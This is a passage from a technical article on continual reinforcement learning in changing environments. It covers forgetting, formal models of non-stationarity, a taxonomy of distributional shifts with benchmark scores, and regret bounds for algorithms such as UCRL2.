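# Continual Reinforcement Learning and Changing Environments: Learning under Repeated Distributional Shift

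## Distributional shift, once and repeatedly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most of the theory assumes that the rules of the agent's surroundings stay the same while it learns. Continual reinforcement learning drops this assumption and covers settings in which the best agents never stop learning, because the rules or goals change, perhaps many times, and the agent must keep acting throughout. Researchers from control engineering study much the same situation under the names "non-stationary environment" and "dynamically varying environment". The central difficulty is that an agent that adapts to the newest conditions tends to lose what it had learned about older ones, which may return.

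### The agent and its environment

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a taxi-driving agent, and a taxi can also introduce the basic vocabulary. At each time step the driver is in some state, such as having an empty cab at the railway station, and takes an action, such as waiting in the queue or heading downtown. The environment, meaning everything the driver does not control, then produces a new state and a reward, a number that might be the fare minus the cost of fuel. The driver's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. It may involve chance, in which case it gives each action a probability.

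The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). Usually there is also a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

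G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, a fare that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many algorithms, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate Q from experience and mostly select the action with the highest estimate.

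An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any state. The usual proofs that a learning algorithm will find the optimal values assume that rewards are bounded and that the transition and reward functions do not change over time (Padakandla, 2020, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*). A taxi driver's day violates the second assumption, because traffic and demand differ between the morning rush hour, lunchtime and the evening. Each period has its own transition probabilities (how long the trip downtown takes, where it leaves the cab) and its own rewards. The context is the set of transition and reward rules in force at a given time, and a changepoint is the time step at which one context replaces another. Experimenters often present contexts as separate stages of training, which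 they call tasks.

A driver with a watch could treat the hour as part of the state, which would make the daily cycle a regular feature of one larger, unchanging MDP. Much of the difficulty arises when an agent has no equivalent of the watch, or when changes follow no schedule.

### Where the shifts come from

A distributional shift is a difference between the distribution of data an agent learned from and the distribution it now encounters. In reinforcement learning, this happens even when the environment never changes, because the agent's own behaviour determines which data it sees. A beginner driver stays near the garage, while a better driver covers the whole city and sees streets the beginner never reached. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect and two less obvious ones. The true value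 of a state depends on the policy, so it changes whenever the policy improves. Many algorithms also train their value estimates partly on their own estimates for the next state, so the targets drift even while the policy stays fixed.

Igl and colleagues tested whether such temporary changes have lasting effects. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through a standard data set and altered the training data during only the first 1,000. In one version they began with a fraction of the images and gradually added the rest, and in two others they supplied wrong labels and slowly corrected them. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. Final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but accuracy on unseen images was considerably lower in all three versions. They used a classifier rather than a reinforcement learning agent because altering an agent's data also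 changes its exploration, which would confound the result. Their evidence from reinforcement learning is more indirect. When they periodically distilled an agent's policy into a freshly initialised network, which was exposed to less of the drift, the agent did better on game levels it had not seen.

Algorithms also differ in how much old data they can use. On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy produced, and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from data from other policies, including older ones, and they usually store this data in a replay buffer.

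A one-off shift comes from outside the agent, typically when training ends and use begins. For example, a robot that learned to walk in a simulator meets a real floor, where the friction differs slightly from the simulated friction, and it no longer needs to be able to walk in the simulator. Khetarpal and colleagues class this under domain adaptation and note that such work generally builds a separate policy for each domain and seldom requires the algorithm to handle change during training.

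Under repeated shift, the environment keeps changing while the agent learns. Padakandla gives the example of an agent that sets the length of the green light for each lane at a road junction, where the state is how full the lanes are. Inflow varies with the time of day and with special events in the city. This makes some queue lengths more likely and others less, so the right green time changes too. Other learners can have the same effect. If several agents share an environment and each keeps improving, the conditions each one faces keep changing, even if nothing else in the environment does. Even a change that looks small to a person can make an agent forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught agents to park in bays at one angle and then at another, and some of them lost the earlier skill.

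Repeated shift differs from a one-off shift in two ways. What the agent learned in the last context becomes its starting point for the next, which can help or hurt. Old contexts may also return, and the agent will then perform worse if it has forgotten what it learned in them. The agent itself causes further drift, since, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, the policy and the environment are both changing.

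### What overwriting costs

Suppose the taxi agent keeps a single number Q for "wait at the station", and after each try with reward r it applies the update

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q).

Each update closes a tenth of the gap between Q, the agent's estimate of the reward for waiting, and the latest reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rule ignores later rewards. In the morning the reward for waiting is always 1, and Q has settled at 1.0. Once the commuters are gone, the reward drops to 0. After n more updates Q equals 0.9ⁿ, which is below one half after seven and about 0.005 after fifty. The agent has adapted well. But when the evening trains arrive and the reward returns to 1, Q takes about 22 updates to climb to 0.9. An agent that had never seen the station and started from Q = 0 would also take 22, so the morning's experience does not speed up relearning.

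This matters only if the old conditions return. If the station has closed for good, the old estimate is useless and the agent was right to overwrite it. But if good and bad periods alternate every fifty tries, the agent has to repeat those 22 updates in every good period.

A different step size does not solve the problem. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, fifty unrewarded tries lower Q only to about 0.61, so the agent is slow to learn that waiting is no longer rewarded, and it still needs 137 updates to get back to 0.9. With 0.5, recovery takes four updates, but a single unlucky try then halves the estimate. Separate Q estimates for the two conditions would help, together with some way of telling which condition holds.

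The count of 22 also makes the agent look better than it is, because it applies only if the agent keeps trying the station. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would stop trying the station after a few bad tries and might never find out that the fares had come back.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A table with a separate number for each state and action confines any damage to the entries that the agent updates. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training on new data can change weights that old skills depend on. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities that results from learning something new. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new things, even when its old skills remain intact. Both problems reflect the stability-plasticity dilemma,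 the tension between protecting old knowledge and learning new things quickly.

Khetarpal and colleagues trace forgetting to the objective used by many algorithms, which divide experience into episodes and maximise the reward within the current one, on the assumption that future episodes will come from the same distribution. Formally, they maximise the return over the next H steps, which is the lifetime return minus everything after step H. Ignoring the later return does little harm in a stationary world. For the taxi, however, it means a long run of updates that serve only the morning rush, even if they worsen performance in the evening. If the future share of each mode of traffic were known, the agent could balance its updates accordingly. On this view, the agent should weight the past in proportion to how well it represents the future. This settles the dilemma in principle, but in practice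 the future is generally unknown and the agent has to rely on a guess.

Perfect retention is therefore the wrong goal. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that a continual learner must do well on everything it has encountered. Someone who learned tennis as a child and has not played since, for example, may well play badly. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new conditions that extend the old ones from new conditions that contradict them. If the new conditions only add a region to the problem, forgetting the old ones has no benefit. If they contradict the old ones, a model should not treat both as equally current, but quick access to the old knowledge is still useful in case the old conditions recur. In the taxi example, the lunch-hour conditions contradict the morning ones every day.

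Pan and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited memory could store all its data and train a separate model for each task. They therefore treat scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources, as a requirement in its own right, alongside stability and plasticity.

### Early work and two surveys

The dilemma is older than continual reinforcement learning. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, wrote that a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events but stay stable in response to irrelevant or often repeated ones. Their network used a test for novelty to address this. One subsystem handled familiar patterns, and another reacted to unfamiliar ones and started a search for a new category. Later authors usually cite Carpenter and Grossberg's 1987 journal article.

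Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how badly an ordinary network could forget what it had learned. French (1999) recounts the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network thoroughly learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right. By contrast, people who learn one set of word pairs and then a conflicting set forget the first fairly gradually. French attributes the network's forgetting to its single set of shared weights. A designer cannot simply remove this cause, because the shared weights also allow the network to generalise.

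Later results showed, however, that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn the old material very quickly, which is not possible with the taxi's single number. Other networks showed no such advantage. French also describes an experiment on rats that looks much like repeated shift. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again made the second switch no faster than the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together at the start could later switch rapidly between them. French attributes the difference to the order of training.

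In the 1990s, Mark Ring and Sebastian Thrun studied the question for agents that act. Ring described continual learning as building complicated behaviours on simpler ones, and Thrun worked on lifelong learning in robots.

Two surveys later brought the scattered research together. Padakandla's survey, circulated in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021, starts from control problems in traffic management, inventory, cloud computing and robotics, where an agent has to keep a system running efficiently as conditions change. The agent succeeds if it loses little reward while learning, or if it ends up with a policy that runs the system well. Khetarpal and colleagues start from lifelong learning. They want an agent that learns online without a fixed training set, does not depend on knowing which task it faces, builds later skills on earlier ones, keeps old abilities and recovers quickly after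 a change.

The two literatures overlap despite their different starting points. Padakandla remarks that Q-learning adapts to a new context but loses the policies for older ones, which is the forgetting problem as it arises in control. According to Pan and colleagues, work labelled "lifelong" tends to stress fast adaptation and work labelled "continual" tends to stress avoiding forgetting, though many authors use the terms interchangeably. The field has also widened. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) includes research on loss of plasticity, transfer between tasks and decisions in non-stationary environments under continual reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, still calls this literature relatively young. It says that no single algorithm is likely to do well in every environment, and that working out which kinds of environment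 a given algorithm suits is a major open problem.

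## Formal descriptions of a changing environment

### Contexts and changepoints

The taxi driver's day fits a model that Padakandla uses to bring the control literature under one description. The model is a family of MDPs, M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, which share one set of states and one set of actions. Each M_k has its own transition function P_k and its own reward function R_k, so each is a separate context. The changepoints T_1 < T_2 < T_3 … are random time steps. If the environment begins in context k_0 and then passes through k_1, k_2 and so on, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is

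P_{k_0}(s′ | s, a) for t < T_1,

P_{k_1}(s′ | s, a) for T_1 ≤ t < T_2,

and likewise for later periods. The reward function switches at the same moments. The context k_2 may be the same as k_0, as when the evening trains bring back the conditions of the morning.

With no changepoint (T_1 = ∞), this is ordinary reinforcement learning in a single MDP. One finite changepoint gives a one-off shift, such as the robot's move from the simulator to a real floor. At the other extreme, the context changes at every step (T_{i+1} = T_i + 1). An agent may then never see two samples from the same context, and its past experience can guide the next step only if the contexts resemble each other or follow a pattern.

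Context changes also widen the search for a good policy, because the best action may depend on the time or the full history as well as the current state. A problem with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies that depend only on the state. If the agent can use a different one at each of twenty time steps, there are more than 10⁹⁵ combinations, even without policies that depend on history. Padakandla calls the full space intractable. Researchers in this tradition therefore aim for either high long-run reward or low regret, which is the reward an agent missed compared with the best policy for each period.

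### When every component may change

Padakandla's model holds the states and actions fixed. Khetarpal and colleagues drop that restriction and write the general continual reinforcement learning problem as

⟨S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t)⟩,

where every component may depend on the time t. The two new symbols are O, the set of possible observations, and x, the function that determines what the agent observes in each state. For the taxi, S changes when a new district opens, A when the city bans left turns, r when fares rise, p when traffic thickens and x when the satellite navigation develops a fault.

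In this generality the problem may have no solution, because an environment that changes arbitrarily gives the agent no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers therefore add assumptions about the form of the change, and two are especially common. Under piecewise change, each component stays fixed between changepoints, as in Padakandla's model. Under Lipschitz change, a component f may drift all the time, but no faster than a constant rate C:

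|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| ≤ C |t − t′| for every input i and all times t and t′.

If the probability that a waiting cab finds a passenger can change by at most C = 0.001 per minute, it can change by at most 0.06 in an hour, so recent experience is a good guide to the next hour. Over ten hours it can change by 0.6, and the bound is of little use. A third approach sets a variation budget, which limits the total amount of change over the whole period but allows that change to be sudden or gradual.

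How much each assumption rules out depends on the minimum length of the pieces or the size of C. When time advances in steps, any sequence of environments counts as piecewise if the pieces may be one step long, and any bounded quantity satisfies the Lipschitz condition if C is large enough. An agent benefits only if the pieces are long compared with the time it needs to learn, or if C is small enough that the environment changes little in that time.

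### Scope and driver

Khetarpal and colleagues classify problems by two further properties. One is the scope of the change, meaning which components vary. In most work, only the transitions, the rewards or both vary, and in 2022 Khetarpal and colleagues knew of no method that allowed every component to change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) deliberately keeps the scope narrow. One set of transition rules covers everything the agent can encounter, and only the reward function differs between tasks. The agent still faces a distributional shift because new rewards lead it to different states.

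The driver of the change describes what causes it, and in particular whether the agent's own actions play a part. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- With a stationary driver, the expected value of each component stays the same over time. The standard example is an agent that receives a series of tasks, each drawn from the same fixed distribution.
- With a passive driver, the environment changes in a way that does not depend on the agent's actions. If z is the current task, the next one follows a rule p(z′ | z).
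- With an active driver, the actions influence the change, so the rule becomes p(z′ | s, a, z). An agent that generates its own practice tasks is in this position.
- With a hybrid driver, some of the change depends on the agent's actions and some does not.

Most experiments in continual reinforcement learning use passive change, which is simpler to set up. Khetarpal and colleagues think hybrid change best represents real applications.

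### A traffic signal and a learning opponent

Padakandla's traffic signal sets the length of the green light from the number of cars in each lane. Suppose ten cars are waiting in a lane and a green light of a given length clears six of them. The next state is a queue of six if two more cars arrive in the meantime, and a queue of twelve if eight arrive. The same state and action lead to different outcomes, so the transition function p has changed. If the reward is minus the number of cars now waiting, the reward function stays the same, as do the possible queues, the available green times and the sensors, so the scope is {p}.

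The driver of the change is passive as long as the inflow depends only on the hour and on events in the city. The signal affects the length of the queue but not how many cars set out for the junction. The change is gradual when traffic builds up over a morning and abrupt when a football match ends, and most contexts return daily or weekly. If motorists learned to avoid the junction because of its long red lights, the signal would influence its own inflow and the driver of the change would become hybrid.

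The second case is an agent whose opponents also learn. The usual model is a Markov game, in which the reward r(s, a_i, a_{−i}) and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a_i, a_{−i}) depend on the agent's own action a_i and on the actions a_{−i} of everyone else. If the others keep their policies fixed, the agent can average over what they do, which gives an ordinary MDP with reward

r(s, a_i) = Σ π(a_{−i} | s) r(s, a_i, a_{−i}),

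where the sum runs over the others' possible actions and π gives their probabilities. The transition probabilities average in the same way. When the others learn, π changes, and the averaged rewards and transitions change with it.

Matching pennies is a simple example of an environment that changes because an opponent learns. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the agent's expected reward for heads is 2q − 1. At q = 0.8 this is 0.6, so the agent learns to show heads. When the opponent notices and lowers q to 0.3, the expected reward for heads falls to −0.4, although the rules of the game are the same. In games where the players also move pieces or occupy territory, the transitions change as well as the rewards, so the scope of the change is {p, r}. Khetarpal and colleagues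 class the driver of the change as hybrid, because the agent can influence what its opponents learn but does not fully control it.

### Change as a hidden variable

Viewed from outside, the game of matching pennies is a fixed system with two learners in it. It seems to change only to a player who cannot observe the other's policy. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any environment in which only the transitions and rewards change can likewise be described as a fixed system that the agent only partly observes. They add the time t to the original state s to form a larger state ŝ = [s, t], and let the agent observe only s. The transition probabilities p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) and the rewards r(ŝ, a) are then fixed functions, because the state now includes the time. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the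 full state. Khetarpal and colleagues also state the converse, that any POMDP can be seen as a non-stationary MDP, but this holds less strictly. The time step identifies the hidden state within a single run, but two runs can produce the same observation at the same time in different hidden states.

The rewriting does not by itself make the problem easier. Most agents could count time steps, but each value of t occurs only once, so knowing it helps only if the environment depends on t in some regular way. The hidden variable becomes useful when it has a few values that recur. Suppose the taxi's station has good periods, when nine waits in ten bring a fare, and bad periods, when one in ten does. A driver who knows this and initially thinks both equally likely can update their probabilities after each wait. One failure lowers the probability of a good period from 0.5 to 0.1, and a second lowers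 it to about 0.01. By comparison, the single running estimate from the earlier example needed 22 updates to recover after a change. A separate literature covers algorithms that infer a hidden context in this way.

Treating the environment as a function of time matches the agent's experience and connects easily with research on supervised learning and on simple repeated choices. However, the usual assumptions of piecewise or Lipschitz change describe only the near future, so the agent can never become certain about the environment as a whole, and methods built on them mostly react to changes. In the hidden-variable view, the complete system is stationary and has well-defined long-run behaviour, which makes it easier to prove that an algorithm converges. The agent can also learn how contexts follow one another and plan for the next one. But it has to act on incomplete observations and, unless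 someone labels the tasks, infer which task it is in.

### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

If change can always be represented by a hidden variable, it is a weak basis for defining continual learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, work on non-stationary environments focuses on assumptions about the environment, whereas continual learning puts more emphasis on the algorithm. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define the field entirely by the behaviour of agents, the best of which never stop learning.

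Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a function from the whole history of actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. They then choose a set of fixed behaviours, which they call a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for each possible setting of the weights. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience, so learning amounts to switching between members. An agent reaches the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like a single member forever. A continual learning agent never reaches the basis. A problem is continual, relative to the chosen basis, if every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

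Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world that contains ten MDPs with different walls and rewards. The environment switches between MDPs with probability 0.001 at each step, so each one lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the agent cannot see which one is active. The basis consists of all policies that follow some fixed table of Q estimates but pick a random action 15% of the time. Each MDP has a different best policy, so no member of the basis can be optimal for long. They compared Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 against a version whose step size shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward per step, which they call unsurprising.

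The constant-step Q-learner counts as a continual learning agent even though, like the taxi at the station, it overwrites what it learned about old contexts. The definition therefore requires an agent to keep learning, but not to retain anything it has learned.

More awkwardly, the classification depends on the basis. Suppose the basis also contained a policy with a memory, which inferred the current MDP from recent rewards and acted accordingly. An agent could settle on that policy and formally stop learning, while its behaviour kept adapting. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a degenerate case, every continual problem becomes non-continual under some other basis. They conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence needs an arbitrary reference point of this sort, but add that the choice is less arbitrary in practice because memory, computing power and network design limit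 what a single fixed behaviour can be. This reply is reasonable for engineering, but it means that "continual" describes a problem together with a type of agent, rather than an environment alone.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write that the field still has no consensus definition. They object to the MDP as a starting point. An MDP has an optimal policy, and an agent that found it could stop learning. MDP theory also usually assumes that an agent can return to earlier states or start again, which is impossible in real life. They prefer a general process in which the next observation may depend on the whole history.

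Because there is no optimal policy to aim for, Bowling and Elelimy propose a different standard of success, hindsight rationality. At each step, they take the agent's history as given and compare the expected reward from the agent's own policies over a fixed horizon with the expected reward after some systematic change to them, such as replacing them all with one fixed policy. The average difference over all steps is the agent's regret for not making that change. If this regret tends to zero for every change in a chosen set, the agent is hindsight rational with respect to that set. The comparison uses only situations the agent got into, so it needs no assumption that the environment repeats itself. As they concede, it also cannot rank two agents, since each will have got into different situations. An early mistake with lasting effects counts at the steps around it, but after that the measure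 covers only how well the agent copes with the consequences.

### Limited agents in a fixed world

An agent may need to keep learning even if its environment doesn't change. Suppose a taxi driver works in a city with fixed rules, where waiting always brings a reward of 1 in the north and 0 in the south. The driver alternates between fifty waits in the north and fifty in the south, but can store only one number and cannot record which district it is in. The best constant estimate of the reward is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the driver instead keeps updating its estimate with a step size of 0.1, the estimate is wrong just after each crossing but nearly right for most of each stretch, and the average squared error falls to about 0.10. A driver that could store two numbers and tell which district it was in could learn both values and then stop updating.

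*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed, on a small constructed problem and on the game of Go, that an algorithm that tracked the best current solution could outperform any algorithm that converged. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the general idea behind this the big world hypothesis. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) summarises it as the claim that the world contains more useful information and more opportunities for action than a bounded agent can represent. A process that is stationary given its complete history can therefore look non-stationary to an agent that stores only a compressed version of that history.

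Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a definition. Let U_t be what the agent has stored at time t, and X_{t+1} the next observation. The environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent if

lim sup I(X_{t+1}; X_{t+2:∞} | U_t) > 0 as t → ∞.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that new observations never stop giving the agent information about the future that it does not already have. The same expression may be zero for an agent with unlimited memory that stored the whole history. Kumar and colleagues regard the combination of a positive value for the first agent and zero for the second as the realistic case. They criticise common test problems for changing abruptly and artificially, as when researchers suddenly scramble the pixels of an image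 set in a new order.

Their framework also defines the field's two main problems by splitting an agent's long-run prediction error into two parts. Forgetting is information about the future that the agent had stored and then dropped. "Implasticity" is information about the future that an observation contained but the agent failed to store. Most experiments instead measure forgetting by retesting old tasks, which gives the same result only if those tasks will return.

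Limited memory alone does not require an agent to keep learning forever. Kumar and colleagues point out that if every part of the history is equally informative about the future, an agent whose memory is full gains nothing by replacing old information with new, so it can stop learning. Endless learning helps when recent experience is more useful than older experience, as with the taxi that stays in one district for fifty waits.

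Most work on the big world hypothesis imposes a limit on the agent from outside, for example a cap on memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. Lewandowski and colleagues describe an environment that can simulate any computation and in which each part changes according to its immediate neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off according to their eight neighbours. The agent is a finite pattern of computation inside this environment. Its capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so the environment is bigger however large the agent grows. They prove that, under a condition on where the agent's inputs come from, the rest of the environment is a POMDP from the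 agent's position.

They then give the agent an objective they call interactivity, which is the complexity of its future behaviour taken alone minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. Complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Random behaviour scores low because the past does not help to predict it, and monotonous behaviour scores low because there is little to predict. This quantity cannot be computed in general, so they approximate it as the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent minus the error of the copy that keeps learning. They prove that an agent that maximises this approximation is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

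The second half of that theorem follows closely from the choice of objective, because once the agent stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is zero. The proof shows that a problem with the desired property exists for agents of every size, but not that an agent with an ordinary reward, such as taxi fares, has to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative. They also ran a test in which an agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with a standard non-linear activation function failed to sustain interactivity, whereas deep linear networks sustained it and reached higher levels with more layers.

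### Five components and three regimes

Researchers also use "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution generalisation" and "non-stationarity" as if they named separate problems. In June 2026 Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, related the three by looking at a single step of interaction. A state s occurs, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and a new state s′ and a reward r follow. The joint probability of all five is

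p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor of the joint distribution corresponds to a component that can change: the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics or the reward mechanism. The policy's implementation changes when, for instance, engineers move it to hardware with lower numerical precision. A distributional shift is a difference in the joint distribution before and after some event, with the policy's parameters held fixed. The regime is "out-of-distribution" when the change happens between training and evaluation, and "non-stationary" when it happens during continuing interaction. A third regime combines the two.

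This definition is narrower than common usage. Under it, the taxi driver who improves and reaches new streets has not met a shift, because only the policy's parameters have changed. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule do not cause a shift either, but a change to that rule does. The definition separates the causes of a change from its effects, but an agent observes only the effects. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it cannot detect the change from its observations until it moves.

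The taxonomy matters in practice because robustness to a change in one component need not carry over to another. For the out-of-distribution regime, Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed published benchmarks, including simulated hand-manipulation tasks. PIE-G, a method for learning from images, lost about 30% of its success rate under severe colour changes and 81% under severe changes of camera view. SGQN, a competing method, lost 64% and 43% respectively. These figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs.

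For the non-stationary regime they ran their own experiments in a grid world of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. They compared the deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer, with two on-policy algorithms, A2C and PPO. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, and after episode 250 one component changed:

- The starting position moved from the bottom edge to the right edge.
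- The agent's local view of the grid shifted by one cell in both directions.
- The agent chose its actions from coarsely rounded values.
- The obstacles began to move by one cell per step.
- The rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target went from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1.

To summarise each response they defined a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

√(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)].

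Z_end is the success rate at the end of the period after the shift, and H is the length of that period, here 150 episodes. T_rec is the time the agent took to return to a success rate of 0.9, or H if it never did. Δ_rec is the gain in success rate from its lowest point to the end of the period. Z_final is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted towards the average before it. The numerator therefore rewards good performance after the shift, and the denominator penalises slow recovery. The mean scores over five runs were as follows.

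| Component that changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No algorithm came first throughout, and the change that DQN handled best, moving obstacles, was the worst for both of the others. The general conclusion that results for one component do not transfer to another seems safe. The exact ranking is less certain, because scores varied widely between the five runs and several of the gaps between algorithms are small by comparison. The adjustment in Z_final also favours agents that started high. If two agents both average 0.5 after the shift, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.63 and the second 0.50, although only the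 first got worse. DQN gained most from this because it had the highest success rate before the shift, 0.96 against 0.81 for A2C and 0.73 for PPO.

In Padakandla's terms, each of these runs has one changepoint. The agents keep learning after it, which makes the regime non-stationary. The original conditions never return, so the experiment measures adaptation but not what the agents forgot.

### One-off and repeated shift compared

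The difference between a one-off and a repeated shift thus depends as much on whether the agent is still learning as on the number of changepoints. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, contrasts Abel and colleagues' definition with the usual practice, in which developers search for a policy, end the learning and deploy the result unchanged. Some settings, such as transfer learning, fall between the two. A transfer learning agent trains on source tasks and then adapts to a target task, but Khetarpal and colleagues note that it generally learns a separate policy for each task and that someone tells it when the task changes. The table describes the typical form of each kind of shift.

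| | One-off shift | Repeated shift |
|---|---|---|
| When learning stops | At deployment, or after a short period of adaptation to the new context | Never, if the problem is continual in Abel and colleagues' sense |
| Whether old contexts return | Usually not, so forgetting the training context does little harm | Often, as with daily traffic, though some contexts disappear for good |
| What is known about the change | The developers know when deployment begins and can often vary the training conditions to prepare for it | Anything from labelled tasks to unannounced changepoints; theory often assumes a limit on the speed, number or total size of the changes |
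| What counts as success | Performance in the new context, either at once or after adaptation | Reward over the agent's whole lifetime, measured for example by regret, long-run average reward or Bowling and Elelimy's hindsight rationality |

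## Regret bounds for environments that change

### The best policy for each period

Most mathematical work on repeated shift measures success by regret, the reward an agent missed. A typical theorem gives an upper bound on regret that holds for every environment of a certain kind. Suppose an environment passes through L periods and the context stays fixed within each one. Let ρ*(t) be the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn in the context in force at step t. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret after T steps as

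Σ (ρ*(t) − r_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where r_t is the reward the agent received at step t. An agent with a regret of 500 after 10,000 steps has missed 0.05 per step on average. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

Measuring regret against the best fixed policy for the whole run can hide a failure to adapt. Suppose the taxi driver can either wait at the station or head downtown. In good periods waiting gives a reward of 1 and heading downtown gives 0, in bad periods the rewards are reversed, and the two kinds of period are equally long. Every fixed policy then averages 0.5, so a driver who always waits at the station has no regret, despite missing half of the available reward, and a driver who adapts well has negative regret. Measured against the best policy for each period, the driver who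 always waits has an average regret of 0.5 per step.

The stricter comparison makes sense only if the changes are limited. Jaksch and colleagues point out that when rewards can change arbitrarily at every step, no algorithm can keep up with the best sequence of actions for every possible sequence of rewards. Researchers who study that setting use the best fixed policy as the benchmark instead.

### UCRL2 with restarts

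The bounds of Jaksch and colleagues depend on the environment's diameter, D. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. If the longest trip across the taxi's city takes an average of 40 one-minute steps by the fastest route, D is 40. D matters because an exploratory action can leave the agent in a bad part of the environment, and getting back may take as many as D steps on average. If some state cannot be reached from another, D is infinite and the bounds provide no guarantee. The theory therefore assumes that no mistake is irreversible, the kind of assumption Bowling and Elelimy object to.

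Their algorithm for a single unchanging MDP, UCRL2, works as follows.

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. From these tries it computes the average reward and the share that led to each next state.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. After N tries, the interval for a reward extends √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N) to either side, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current time step and δ is the accepted probability of failure. A similar formula limits how far the transition probabilities can be from the observed shares. Any MDP that fits all of these limits counts as plausible.
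3. Among the plausible MDPs, the agent finds the one that promises the highest average reward, and adopts a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of tries for some pair of state and action. Then it returns to the first step.

The optimism in the third step makes the agent explore. If the policy earns as much as the agent estimated, nothing is lost. If it earns less, the agent has gathered data about the actions it overestimated, and their intervals shrink. To find the optimistic MDP, the agent runs a modified form of value iteration, the standard method of computing values by repeated updates. Each update uses the highest plausible reward for every action and moves as much probability as the limits allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

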